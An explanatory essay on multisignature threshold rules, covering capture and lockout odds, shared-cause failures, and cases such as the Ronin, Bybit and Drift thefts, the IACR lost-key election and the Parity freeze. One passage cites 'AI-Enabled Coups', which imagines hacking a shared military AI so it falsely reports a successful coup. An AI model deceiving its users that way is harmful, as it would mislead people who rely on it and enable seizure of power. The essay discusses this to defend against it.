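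For keys that are easier to use, the conclusion agrees with Sah's formula. When signers are rarely missing, a higher threshold adds few lockouts. In the last section's table, with q at 1%, the best rule for five signers went from 2-of-5 to 3-of-5 when u fell from 5% to 1%.

For keys that are harder to steal, the two models disagree. Sah proves that, if a capture costs at least as much as a lockout (c ≥ 1), his K falls as q falls, so the best threshold for safer keys is lower or the same. In the same table, with u at 5%, the best rule goes from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5 when q falls from 5% to 1%. Two safe keys already stop almost every attack, so requiring a third prevents few captures but causes as many lockouts as it did when q was 5%.

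Ray and Saraswathi's result depends on two of their assumptions. The first is that a coin flip decides who wins when both the owner and the attacker can sign. If the owner instead loses everything in that case, as in Eyal's model, the same algebra gives τ* = 1/√a. The attacker's parameter b drops out, so on these curves a safe would not affect the best threshold.

The second problem is the shape of the curves. With b = 2.5, the attacker's chance of meeting a unanimous threshold is 1 − 1.25, or minus 25%. This does no harm in the example, because the chance is still positive at the formula's threshold of 0.77. But whenever b is more than three times a, the formula gives a threshold at which the attacker's chance is negative. With a = 1 and b = 4, that threshold is 0.87, where the chance is minus 50%. If we don't let the chance fall below zero, the best threshold is 0.71, and it drops to 0.63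 when b rises to 5. So once b exceeds three times a, better protection lowers the best threshold in this model too.

The wallet in the example also performs very poorly. At the recommended ratio, the owner can reach the money only 70% of the time, the attacker can reach it 25% of the time, and the expected loss is 39% of the balance. The value 0.77 therefore illustrates the method but is no guide for a real account.

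The ratio of threshold to keys would not by itself determine a real group's choice, since 3-of-4, 7-of-9 and 10-of-13 are all close to 0.77. Ray and Saraswathi also study thresholds that fall with time, which raise separate questions about emergencies.

### What the keys in these models lack

These models depend on guessed probabilities, like the formulas in the last section. Eyal writes that studies of how often people lose or leak their keys are "critically missing", and he and Mouallem know of no public statistics on this.

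Sah's formula and both of Eyal's models also assume that keys fail independently. Eyal mentions that they might not, because an owner may lose access to a place where two keys are kept, or two employees may defect together. Ray and Saraswathi make a different assumption, that the owner's chance of meeting the threshold is independent of the attacker's. Theft violates this assumption because a stolen key lowers the owner's chance and raises the attacker's.

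The last omission matters most for a quorum of people, who, unlike keys, can judge a payment and ask for money in return for a signature. Sah's committee members can misjudge a project, but they have nothing to gain from the decision. For real signers, the chance of a compromise depends partly on what they guard. If the three directors' account grows from $10,000 to $10 million, their keys are no more likely to be lost in a fire, but Ana, Ben and Chloe can expect much larger bribes.

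## What happens when signers fail together?

Suppose one technician looks after the laptops on which Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their keys. The calculation for their 2-of-3 rule gave a 0.03% chance of capture by multiplying one director's 1% by another's. But anyone who bribes the technician gets all three keys. If the chance of that is 0.5% a year, the chance of capture is about 0.53%, almost eighteen times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the technician.

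### A floor under the chance of capture

Let c now be the probability of a common cause that captures every signer. (In the last section, c stood for a ratio of costs.) The group is captured if that event happens, or if it doesn't happen but at least m signers fail separately:

Chance of capture = c + (1 − c) × P

Here P is the binomial chance of capture we calculated earlier. The second term is never negative, so the chance of capture is at least c at any threshold. The next table again uses five signers with q = 1% and u = 5%, and adds a common cause with c = 0.1%.

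| Rule | Capture if signers fail only separately | Capture with the common cause | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% | 0.198% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.000005% | 0.100% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00000001% | 0.100% | 22.6% |

Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 divides the chance of capture by about 200 without the common cause, but lowers it by only 1% with it. Lockout rises from 0.12% to 2.3% in both cases. Adding signers doesn't help either, since an 11-of-21 group that depends on the same technician also has a 0.1% chance of capture, but halving c would halve that chance.

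The common cause adds almost the same amount to every row, so it hardly affects which threshold is best, but it does affect where a group should direct its effort. For a 3-of-5 group, a common cause with a chance of one in 100,000, which is too small for anyone to measure, is already as likely as all the other routes to capture combined.

Many common causes reach only some of the signers. Let g be the largest number that any one event can reach. That event can capture the group if g is at least m, and can lock it out if g is at least n − m + 1. A group survives both dangers if

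m ≥ g + 1 and n − m ≥ g

These are the conditions from the first section for surviving f faulty signers, with g in place of f. To find g, a group has to list the employers, suppliers, devices and sources of information that its signers share.

### Ronin, 2022

Ronin is a blockchain built by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge held money that users had moved over from Ethereum and paid out when five of nine validator computers signed. In March 2022, attackers who had compromised one Sky Mavis employee obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital version of the dollar.

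Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. On paper, the 5-of-9 rule could just survive the failure of the whole company, because four signatures were one too few for a theft and the other five validators could carry on without Sky Mavis. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021, when the company was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, which left g at five instead of four.

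One company's systems could therefore produce all five approvals. Probably no person reviewed the withdrawals, since validators sign automatically and Ronin promised that its rebuilt bridge would not release such sums without human involvement. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the threshold was five because some validators had fallen behind the chain or become stuck. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised it to eight. If each validator is out of action 5% of the time, that change raises the chance of lockout from 0.003% to 7.1%. It also lets any two validators block all withdrawals.

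The same notice names the small number of validators as the root cause. Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually over 100. More validators help only if other organisations run them. If Sky Mavis had run ten of 21 validators and still had a forgotten permission to sign for an eleventh, the attackers could have met an 11-of-21 threshold in the same way.

### Bybit, 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025 without any signer colluding or any key being copied. Its signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two company wallets, but hackers had altered the web page the signers used, and the signatures gave the hackers control of the sending wallet.

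The page came from Safe, which supplies multisignature software. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, traced the alteration to a Safe developer's computer. According to DL News, Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

Investigators found the altered code on the computers of three Bybit signers, according to Digital Money Box's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. All three approved the transaction, but they relied on the same false page, so their approvals were not independent. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all of Bybit's signers used this page, so even a threshold that required every signer's approval could have failed.

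The counting rule for people also works for tools. If every signer in a blocking group (three signers for 3-of-5) checks each transaction with different software on a separate device, and refuses to sign when the two displays disagree, one corrupted page can no longer produce a quorum.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, imagine a similar failure in an army. Most officers take advice from the same AI system, and a few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. The scenario is hypothetical, but the Bybit theft shows that the mechanism works on people who are trying to be careful. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries use AI from several independent projects, and warn that even separate suppliers have a single point of failure if they all rely on one project's AI.

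### Drift, 2026

On 1 April 2026, Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). Drift's Security Council controlled the platform under a 2-of-5 rule. The security firm BlockSec concluded that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful instructions in advance. A Solana feature lets signatures stay valid indefinitely, so the attacker did not have to deceive both members on the same day.

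Drift considered "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation" the likely cause, according to a statement quoted by the security firm Cyfrin. BlockSec wrote its analysis before Drift had published a full post-mortem, and it is not clear whether one deception fooled both members or each fell for a different one. The two approvals may therefore have reflected only one independent judgement. All the members kept their keys on offline devices, but this made no difference because, as Cyfrin points out, they could not verify what they were signing.

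A higher threshold might have helped here, unlike at Bybit, because each person has a separate chance of seeing through a deceptive request. Suppose that an attacker approaches all five members and fools each with a probability of 30%. The chance of getting at least two signatures is 47%. The chance of a successful attack would be 16% under a 3-of-5 rule and 3% under 4-of-5. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 therefore divides the risk by about five, compared with 200 in the earlier figures. The common cause is the attacker's campaign, which raises every member's chance of failing from 1% to 30% at the same time.

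These figures also assume that members decide independently. If seeing a colleague's signature on the request reassures a member, the second approval is easier to get than the first.

### Why three outsiders can stop a 6-of-8 council

The best-developed rule for protecting against signers who share an employer is the stage 1 rule for rollup security councils. It requires at least eight members, approval by at least 75% of them, and enough members from outside the organisation that runs the rollup to block a decision.

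For a 6-of-8 council, the blocking group is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 members. If three members are outsiders, the host organisation has at most five signatures and needs at least one more from outside, whereas with only two outsiders it would have six and could act alone.

Let o be the number of outsiders. The host cannot act alone if its n − o members are fewer than m, which means

n − o ≤ m − 1

We can rearrange this to o ≥ n − m + 1, which is the condition for the outsiders to be a blocking group. So whatever m and n are, if there are enough outsiders to stop the host from acting alone, there are also enough to stop it from acting at all. Three outsiders who refuse to sign can therefore hold up an urgent and legitimate repair. Any three of the host's five members can do the same.

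L2BEAT explains the 75% threshold as a way to give the proof system about half of the power. It is halfway between requiring a simple majority, which would make overruling the proof system fairly easy, and requiring unanimity, which would almost never allow it. The eight-member minimum also matters, because a 3-of-4 quorum meets the 75% threshold too, but only three members could capture it and two could block it.

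A 6-of-8 council can satisfy the rule with exactly three outsiders, and the host then has to win over only one of them. On an m-of-n council with o outsiders, the host needs m − (n − o) outside signatures, so each seat that passes from an insider to an outsider adds one. Buterin calls the requirement "still far from perfect" as a remedy for common causes.

One way to limit the power to stall is to set a lower threshold for actions that only restore normal service. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes how the rollup Scroll did this. A small group could pause the network in an emergency, and a blocking minority of the council could then have kept it frozen by refusing to lift the pause. Scroll therefore let a minority of the council lift the pause. If any three of twelve members can restart the network, it stays frozen only if at least ten refuse.

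L2BEAT worried about how often rollups were relying on such arrangements. Starknet, another rollup, counted on three of its twelve council members to take over if its only regular operator failed or censored users, but taking over requires equipment and coordination that the members might not have. L2BEAT proposed that users should stay protected even if the council never acts again. A commenter on its forum objected that stage 1 relies on an honest majority of the council to fix problems, whereas the proposal would require a rollup to be "fully self-sufficient even if governance disappears". The commenter wanted to reserve that requirement for stage 2.

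### Signers whom one person can replace

The rule depends on knowing who is an outsider. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, written for the rollup Arbitrum, warns that identity checks cannot show whether a correctly identified member is a proxy for someone else.

Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, shows how hard the classification can be. Nine of twelve parties must approve an upgrade. Coinbase is one of the twelve, and the other eleven are separate companies and individuals, far more than the four the rule requires. But as of February 2026, Base's descriptions of ten of those eleven mentioned some tie to Base or Coinbase. Several run businesses on Base, one used to work in Coinbase's legal department, and another helped build the network. These ties don't make anyone dishonest, and a bad upgrade would hurt a business that runs on Base. But they give members a reason to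 stay on good terms with Coinbase, and several might feel that pressure at once.

Employment is a stronger tie. Suppose that a 3-of-5 group consists of a manager, two people she can dismiss, and two independent signers. The manager has a 1% chance of turning dishonest, and each independent signer has a 1% chance of being compromised. If each subordinate gives in to a dishonest manager half the time, she gets the two other signatures she needs about 26% of the time. The chance of capture is then 0.26%, about 260 times the chance for five independent signers. Even if each subordinate gives in only one time in ten, the chance is 0.014%, or fourteen times that for five independent signers.

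Someone who can replace signers has even more power. Davidson and colleagues count refusals by officials among the checks on political leaders, and cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. If one eligible person in ten would sign anything, a leader who needs three signatures and can replace anyone who refuses will get them after about thirty appointments, and the three approvals will reflect only the leader's judgement.

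Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any single person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. They propose that orders either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking officials, "with possible judicial vetoes". If a head of state appoints and can dismiss the officials, their approvals may add little to the head of state's own, but a judge with a protected post adds a separate approval. Davidson and colleagues also see senior insiders as the main threat inside AI companies, and want security measures there to withstand even the most senior executives. One measure is for several people to review all code used to develop a model, though they acknowledge that two people could conspire to write and approve harmful code.

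Appointment rules can slow a takeover. Arbitrum's token holders elect its twelve council members in two groups of six, for one-year terms. Someone who won all six seats in one election could block a council that needs nine approvals, but would be three short of controlling it. L2BEAT reports that the company operating Arbitrum cannot count on any member to sign automatically. At Taiko, another rollup, the team chose all nine council members, some of whom are its own employees.

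Scroll's team also chose its council, although L2BEAT describes the members as independent and technically skilled. They protected users against bad upgrades by checking each one closely, and often found errors in the team's instructions. Their independence did not stop the team from dissolving the council by its own decision. L2BEAT would have preferred a vote of token holders and a delay of at least 30 days, instead of the usual seven.

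A second approval stage adds no protection if the same people staff both stages. Arbitrum once had a 7-of-12 group that could make upgrades after a delay, and a 9-of-12 group that was meant to stop bad ones. According to a proposal on Tally, a site where token holders vote, the two groups had the same twelve members. Stopping an upgrade took nine signers, so if seven agreed on a harmful one, the other five could not stop it. The effective threshold was therefore 7-of-12. Both groups now need nine signatures.

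### What independence costs

Outsiders usually have other jobs and know less about the system than the people who built it. Suppose insiders on a 6-of-8 council are unavailable 5% of the time and outsiders 20% of the time, and a dishonest host has a 10% chance of winning over each outsider. The next table shows what happens as the number of outsiders grows.

| Outsiders on a 6-of-8 council | Outsiders the host must win over | Chance that a dishonest host succeeds | Chance of lockout |
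|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.1% | 12.4% |

With these invented probabilities, each additional outsider divides the host's chance by about four to seven and raises the risk of lockout by about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. On these figures, a group that fears its host should go beyond the required minimum of three outsiders, unless its decisions are so urgent that a one-in-ten chance of lockout would be ruinous.

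Even diligent signers take time to act. L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum's council, whose members run their own checking tools, takes at least 24 hours on average. It adds that some members may be unwilling to sign under pressure, and that an attacker could create a false emergency to hurry them. The same diligence makes members hard to deceive. In July 2026, L2BEAT wrote that no attack through malware or social engineering had yet succeeded against a rollup security council. That is encouraging, but there are few such councils and their record is short. Drift's group was also called a security council, but it had five members and a 40% threshold.

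Outsiders can bring back the dependence they were meant to remove if they rely on the host for information. If the host both explains an upgrade and supplies the program that checks it, they are in the same position as Bybit's signers, who all relied on one page. Scroll's team wrote step-by-step guides and tools for its council. L2BEAT notes that nobody could assume these were trustworthy, but thinks they led more members to check, because auditing an existing tool's code is much quicker than building a new tool. At least enough members to block an upgrade must do that audit, or use other tools, before the council's approvals count as separate judgements.

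## How have real quorums been locked out?

The thieves who robbed Ronin, Bybit and Drift obtained all the signatures they needed. A lost key, a broken mechanism or empty seats caused each of the lockouts below.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for people who study codes, voted in autumn 2025 for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, a website that encrypts ballots and adds them up while they are still encrypted.

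Three members of the election committee, called trustees, each held a key, and decrypting the total took all three keys. The association required all three so that "no two trustees could collude" to find out the result or read individual votes, according to its statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. Two trustees did their part after voting closed on 16 November. The third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his key, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

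The trustees could not have falsified the count. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain in *REACTIVE* that anyone can check the result in voting systems of this kind without a key, while the secrecy of the votes depends on the trustees. Capture would let trustees read ballots they should not, and lockout would leave the election without a result.

The association cancelled the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voters, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, took his place. The association also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. IACR now lists officers with terms from 2026 to 2028, so the second vote evidently produced a result.

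heise online's *WTF* described the new rule as a slight weakening of security. To see what the association gave up and gained, suppose that each trustee has a 1% chance of joining a plot or having the key stolen, and a 1% chance of losing it.

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The change makes capture about 300 times more likely and lockout about 100 times less likely. On these figures, the old rule is better only if a breach of secrecy is more than 99 times as bad as a second election. Some societies might think it is, because a second election takes a month and a leaked ballot can never be made secret again. But if the chance that a trustee turns dishonest is 0.1% instead of 1%, a breach would have to be about 9,800 times as bad for the old rule to be better.

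A society that held one election a year, each with a 3% chance of lockout, would have a 36% chance of at least one lockout in fifteen years.

A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) objected that the new rule allows the collusion between two trustees that the old one was meant to stop, and suggested 3-of-5. Reading the ballots would still take three trustees, and the risks of collusion and lockout would each be about 0.001%, but the society would have to find two more trustees as careful and honest as the first three.

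Requiring the third key may have protected the ballots less than it appears to from the table. Benaloh and colleagues write that trustees typically all run identical software and often "just push the buttons they are told to". If there is a 0.1% chance that this software leaks every key, requiring two keys instead of three raises the chance of capture only from 0.100% to 0.130%.

### Why the society used 3-of-3

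According to the podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), Helios did not yet support a 2-of-3 rule. Each trustee makes a key alone, and the election's secret key is the sum of the three. Benaloh and colleagues note that this takes a dozen or so lines of code, which a trustee can review.

A true threshold takes more work. The trustees have to exchange encrypted shares, so they must all be present together or come back for several rounds, and even an expert may be reluctant to review the code on the spot. Mistakes are also easier to make. Benaloh and colleagues show that one published method is insecure when most of the trustees are dishonest. In their example with three trustees, a dishonest one can choose the key for the whole election without the honest trustee's checks detecting it.

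They also describe a way to get the effect of a 2-of-3 threshold without new cryptography. Suppose the trustees are Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana gives a copy of her key to Ben, Ben gives a copy of his to Chloe, and Chloe gives a copy of hers to Ana. Each of them now holds two of the three keys, and any two of them together hold all three.

### The Parity wallets: every key safe, no money

Parity Technologies made a multisignature wallet for Ethereum, and 587 of these wallets froze on 6 November 2017 with 513,774.16 ether inside, worth about $160 million. No signer had lost a key, become unreachable or refused to sign. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog on the security of such systems, called the event a hack.

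Each wallet was a small program that held money and passed its instructions to a library, a program shared by all the wallets that contained the rules for checking signatures and making payments. *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, explains that Parity put the library on the blockchain on 20 July but left out a setup step, so anyone could claim ownership of it. A user known as devops199 ran the setup function, became the owner and deleted the library, which left the wallets unable to make payments.

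One person who was not a signer on any of the 587 wallets froze them all. A 1-of-5 wallet froze as completely as a 5-of-5 wallet, and no other choice of m and n would have helped.

Parity could have prevented this. According to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, the company confirmed it had first heard of the danger three months earlier. A user had recommended running the missing setup step, but Parity had not considered that someone might destroy the library.

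This was Parity's second disaster of the year, and the two are often confused. In July, thieves exploited a programming mistake to take over other people's wallets and steal about 150,000 ether, worth just over $30 million, according to The Register's *$30 million below Parity* (2017). Friendly hackers moved another 377,000 ether to safety. The theft was a capture, although the thieves needed no signer's key or consent. Parity released the faulty library the next day in response to the theft.

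Only a change to Ethereum itself could release the frozen money. In December 2017 Parity published four versions of a proposal that would let people revive a deleted program by putting new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed urged caution. The danger is that people who have dealt with a program rely on nobody being able to replace it later. Another proposal, EIP-999, also required the computers that run Ethereum to adopt new rules. Parity said it would follow the community's wishes, but the community did not agree on a rescue and the ether stayed frozen. The largest known victim was Polkadot, a project led by Parity's founder, which had $98 million frozen.

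An owner can limit such a loss by splitting the money equally between two wallets that run unrelated software. One faulty program can then freeze only half the money, though a freeze is no less likely.

### A labour board without enough members

The US National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers, workers and unions, has five seats and by law needs three members for a quorum. This differs slightly from a 3-of-5 signature rule, because the law counts members in office, and two members of a three-person panel can then decide a case. But three empty seats stop the Board just as three missing signers stop a 3-of-5 group.

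In late 2007 the Board had four members, and two were about to leave. The law lets the Board delegate its powers to a group of three members, with two as a quorum, so it delegated them to three members. One of the three left a few days later, and the other two decided nearly 600 cases over the next 27 months.

In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group using powers delegated by the National Labor Relations Board had to keep three members, so it could not lawfully act with two. The four dissenting justices thought the wording of the law allowed the arrangement. Under the ruling, the Board cannot prepare for a shortage of members by delegating its powers to a group that will soon shrink to two.

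The Board lost its quorum again in January 2025. Two seats were already empty, so it needed all three remaining members, as if it were a 3-of-3 group. On 27 January President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, whose term ran until 2028, leaving two members. A court ordered her reinstatement in March and she returned briefly, but in May the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal to stand while the case continued. Another member's term ended in August, which left one. In December the Senate confirmed two new members, enough to bring the Board back to three.

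The Board's regional offices kept investigating complaints and holding union elections throughout, under powers the Board had delegated to them years earlier. For most of the year, though, nobody could rule on the cases that only the Board can decide.

### Who could repair the rule?

| | Cryptologists' election | Parity wallets | Labor Relations Board, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One lost key | Shared program deleted | Three of five seats empty |
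| Signers missing | 1 of 3 | None | 3 of 5 |
| Could the group act later? | Yes, by voting again | No | Yes, but the parties had to wait |
| Who could repair it? | The association | The people running Ethereum | The President and the Senate |

The cryptologists recovered fastest because they could hold a new election without the lost key. The original votes were gone, but the voters could cast them again. The owners of the Parity wallets could not start over because their ether existed only in the wallets, and most of the people who could have rescued them had no money at stake.

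IACR's *Bylaws* (2008) require the members' approval before any substantial change to the voting system. The association announced the 2-of-3 rule and opened the new election on the same day, so it evidently did not think this change needed a vote. If it had, it would have needed a working election system to hold that vote before it could make the repair. The bylaws do let the association return to its old paper ballots at any time without asking the members.

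The President broke the Labor Relations Board's quorum by dismissing a member, and also held part of the power to restore it, because only the President can nominate members. A President who dismisses a member and nominates nobody can keep the Board from acting without any member refusing to take part. Whoever controls appointments to a group can therefore stop it from acting, as well as control its decisions.

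### Replacing a lost signer

A group that promptly replaces lost signers regains its margin for further losses, but each replacement needs the approval of some number of signers, r.

Suppose a 4-of-6 group lets any two members replace a signer. Two dishonest members can then replace two honest ones with their friends and approve whatever they like. In general, if replacing a signer takes r signatures and approving an action takes m, and r is lower than m, then r dishonest signers are enough to take control of the group.

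If r is at least m, replacement offers no such shortcut, but it is possible only while enough signers remain to approve it. A 3-of-3 group can never replace a lost signer this way, because the other two are too few. A 3-of-5 group with r = 3 can replace one or two lost signers but not three, so it should act after the first loss, even though its ordinary work continues as usual.

Setting r one higher than m also stops m captured signers from expelling the others. If r is three in a 3-of-5 group, three captured signers can expel the other two and keep control permanently. If r is four, they can still approve a bad payment, but they can't remove the honest members. However, the group can then replace one lost signer but not two.

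A group can also let an outsider, such as a court or a parent company, replace its members. That works even after a complete lockout, but someone could then take control of the group through the outsider. Some wallets instead lower their threshold after a long period without activity.

A group that fills empty seats slowly is much more likely to lack a quorum. Suppose that signers in a 3-of-5 group serve for five years on average and leave independently of one another. If filling an empty seat takes three months, each seat is empty 4.8% of the time and the group lacks a quorum 0.1% of the time. If it takes one year, the group lacks a quorum 3.5% of the time, and if it takes two years, 14%. The Labor Relations Board is likely to do worse at the same average delay, because one President and one Senate fill every seat, so a quarrel between them can hold up all the nominations at once.

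### Testing the recovery

A signing drill like the one at ENS shows how quickly signers respond, but a group also needs to know whether it can manage without some of them. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the trustees could encrypt a few test votes before an election opens and decrypt them three times, leaving out a different trustee each time. If a key fails, they can make new keys before anyone votes. If Yung had already lost his key when voting opened, even a simple test with all three trustees would have revealed it a month earlier. The test would not detect a key lost during voting, so the group also needs the spare trustee.

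The Parity wallets worked normally until their shared library disappeared, so a drill would not have saved them. The company might have saved them by making someone responsible for asking what would happen if the library failed, and by giving that person the authority to act on the user's warning.

Each member's term on the Labor Relations Board has an end date set years in advance, so the President could nominate a successor and the Senate could vote before the seat is empty. If they did, an unexpected departure would use up one of the Board's two spare seats instead of leaving the Board without a quorum.

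## How long does it take to collect enough approvals?

Ana, Ben and Chloe each took a fixed time to answer, so we could simply read off the moment of the m-th approval, which sets the group's waiting time. Real delays vary from one request to the next, so a group needs an average. In the simplest model, signers reply independently, and one who has not yet replied is equally likely to do so in any given minute, however long they have had the request. Statisticians call such delays exponential. Suppose that each signer takes an hour on average. While five signers have yet to reply, replies come in five times as fast as from one person, so the first takes 1/5 of an hour, or 12 minutes. Four signers remain, and the next reply takes 1/4 of an hour. The third takes 1/3 of an hour, and the 3-of-5 group has its quorum after an average of 47 minutes. For any m and n,

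Average wait = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1) = H(n) − H(n − m)

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H(0) = 0. If signers take two hours on average instead of one, the wait doubles.

| Rule | Average wait (hours) | Approved within 10 minutes | Approved within an hour | Chance of capture (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.20 | 57% | 99% | 4.9% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.45 | 17% | 94% | 0.098% |
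| 3-of-5 | 0.78 | 2.8% | 74% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 1.28 | 0.24% | 39% | 0.000005% |
| 5-of-5 | 2.28 | 0.009% | 10% | 0.00000001% |
| 3-of-9 | 0.38 | 15% | 98% | 0.008% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.75 | 0.6% | 80% | 0.000001% |

Each additional approval takes longer to get than the one before. Raising the threshold from 1-of-5 to 2-of-5 adds 15 minutes, while raising it from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 adds an hour, because the group is then waiting for one particular person.

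A 3-of-9 group is twice as fast as a 3-of-5 group and much harder to lock out, since seven signers would have to be missing instead of three. But an attacker can choose from 84 trios instead of ten, so capture is about eight times more likely. If the group also raises its threshold to five when it adds the four signers, capture becomes about 800 times less likely than under 3-of-5, but the group is only two minutes faster. Adding signers can therefore make a group much faster or much safer from capture, but not both.

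If the signers share a weakness, choosing a faster quorum may raise the chance of capture by a smaller proportion than the table suggests. With the 0.1% common cause from the earlier example, the chance of capture is 0.101% for 3-of-5 and 0.108% for 3-of-9.

### Available by when?

A group with a deadline cares less about its average wait than about the chance of being in time. Let p be the share of signers who reply before the deadline. The binomial formula then gives the chance that at least m of them do. With exponential delays averaging an hour, p = 1 − e^(−t) for a deadline of t hours. For one hour p is 63%, and a 3-of-5 group succeeds with probability

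10 × p³ × (1 − p)² + 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.34 + 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.74 (after rounding)

For one minute p is 1.7%, and the group succeeds about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 requests.

The chance u that a signer is unavailable is 1 − p. For these signers, the 5% in the earlier tables corresponds to a three-hour deadline, with which a 3-of-5 group is locked out 0.12% of the time. With a one-hour deadline, u is 37% and the same group is locked out 26% of the time. To meet that deadline 99% of the time, its signers would have to answer in 27 minutes on average.

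### Sleep, travel and reading

Real signers are more likely to reply at some times of day than at others. Suppose each sleeps for eight hours a day and nobody can wake them. If twelve signers live at even intervals around the globe, exactly eight are awake at any moment, so a 9-of-12 group never has a quorum awake. If all twelve lived in one city, they would have a quorum for sixteen hours a day.

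Spreading signers across time zones therefore helps only if the threshold is no more than about two-thirds of the group. Five evenly spread signers always have at least three awake, which is just enough for 3-of-5. With eight evenly spread signers, enough are awake for 6-of-8 for only a third of the day.

This supports a commenter on the forum of Optimism, another rollup, who thought that time zones and sleep would constrain a 6-of-8 council less than a 9-of-12 one. Without sleep, their average waits would be nearly the same, at 1.22 and 1.27 hours. Any council that follows the 75% rule has to be able to wake people up. Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* lists willingness to get up at 3am for a drill among the qualities of a good member.

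In *Use Case Specific Requirements*, part of the Security Alliance's guidance on multisignatures, Patka, Arone and colleagues want emergency groups to have enough signers available around the clock to meet the threshold. The Security Alliance is a blockchain security organisation. A group in one time zone would need a night shift to meet this standard, and a thief can choose to attack at night.

Travel and offline keys also delay approvals. A signer whose key is in a bank vault that closes at 5pm on Friday and reopens at 9am on Monday cannot sign for 64 hours, even if they respond to the request immediately. The vault makes the key harder to steal, so the group again gives up speed for protection from capture. Under Optimism's *Internal Operating Procedures*, council members must tell the others before they go offline, and must first make sure that the council can manage without them.

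Signers also have to read what they approve. If each of the five needs half an hour to check a transaction, the average wait rises from 12 to 42 minutes under 1-of-5, and from 47 to 77 minutes under 3-of-5. Signers can save that half hour by approving without checking, but then they are much easier to deceive.

### Targets and drills

Some councils publish target response times. Lewellen, who co-wrote a guide to security councils for the security firm OpenZeppelin, gives the examples of 30 minutes to pause a system after detecting a severe attack and 48 hours to review a proposed repair. Threshold DAO's *Urgent Response and Multisig Signing Procedures*, written for a committee of nine that includes three volunteers, does not choose between 12, 24 and 48 hours. Optimism's public procedures set no target in hours. They require each of the fourteen key holders to prove about every three months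 that they still have their key, which detects lost keys but does not measure speed. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1* puts safety before liveness "wherever practicable", so any slowness is partly deliberate.

ZKsync's council has the most detailed targets. Four of its twelve members should respond within 15 minutes, four more within an hour and the last four within nine hours. Under the exponential model, a group fast enough to get its fourth reply after 15 minutes would get its last after about two hours. The council allows nine hours, which is long enough for a member to sleep through the night before replying.

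In the December 2024 drill, the members beat their targets. According to ZK Nation, eight of nine teams acknowledged the alert within two minutes (the four individual members counted as one team). Ten of the twelve members had reported in the group chat within half an hour. Five signatures arrived within 25 minutes, and a temporary freeze needed only three. The members would have needed more time to agree on a repair, and they had trouble seeing one another's signatures in the web application.

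The ENS drill also left out the work of judging a transaction. ENS reminded its members to check what they signed, but the transactions were empty. Drills of this kind show the least time a group could need. The Security Alliance recommends a full emergency simulation with all signers every year, in which the organisers time how long it takes to reach the threshold.

### What took the time in real emergencies

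Arbitrum has published dated accounts of several emergency actions by its 9-of-12 council, so readers can separate the wait for signatures from the work that came before.

| Action | From alert to a transaction ready to sign | Signing and execution |
|---|---|---|
| Software upgrade, September 2024 | About three days | About a day to get nine signatures, then about three days' deliberate delay |
| Change to one setting, October 2025 | 85 minutes | 42 minutes |
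| Block on one faulty instruction, May 2026 | 66 hours | 40 minutes |

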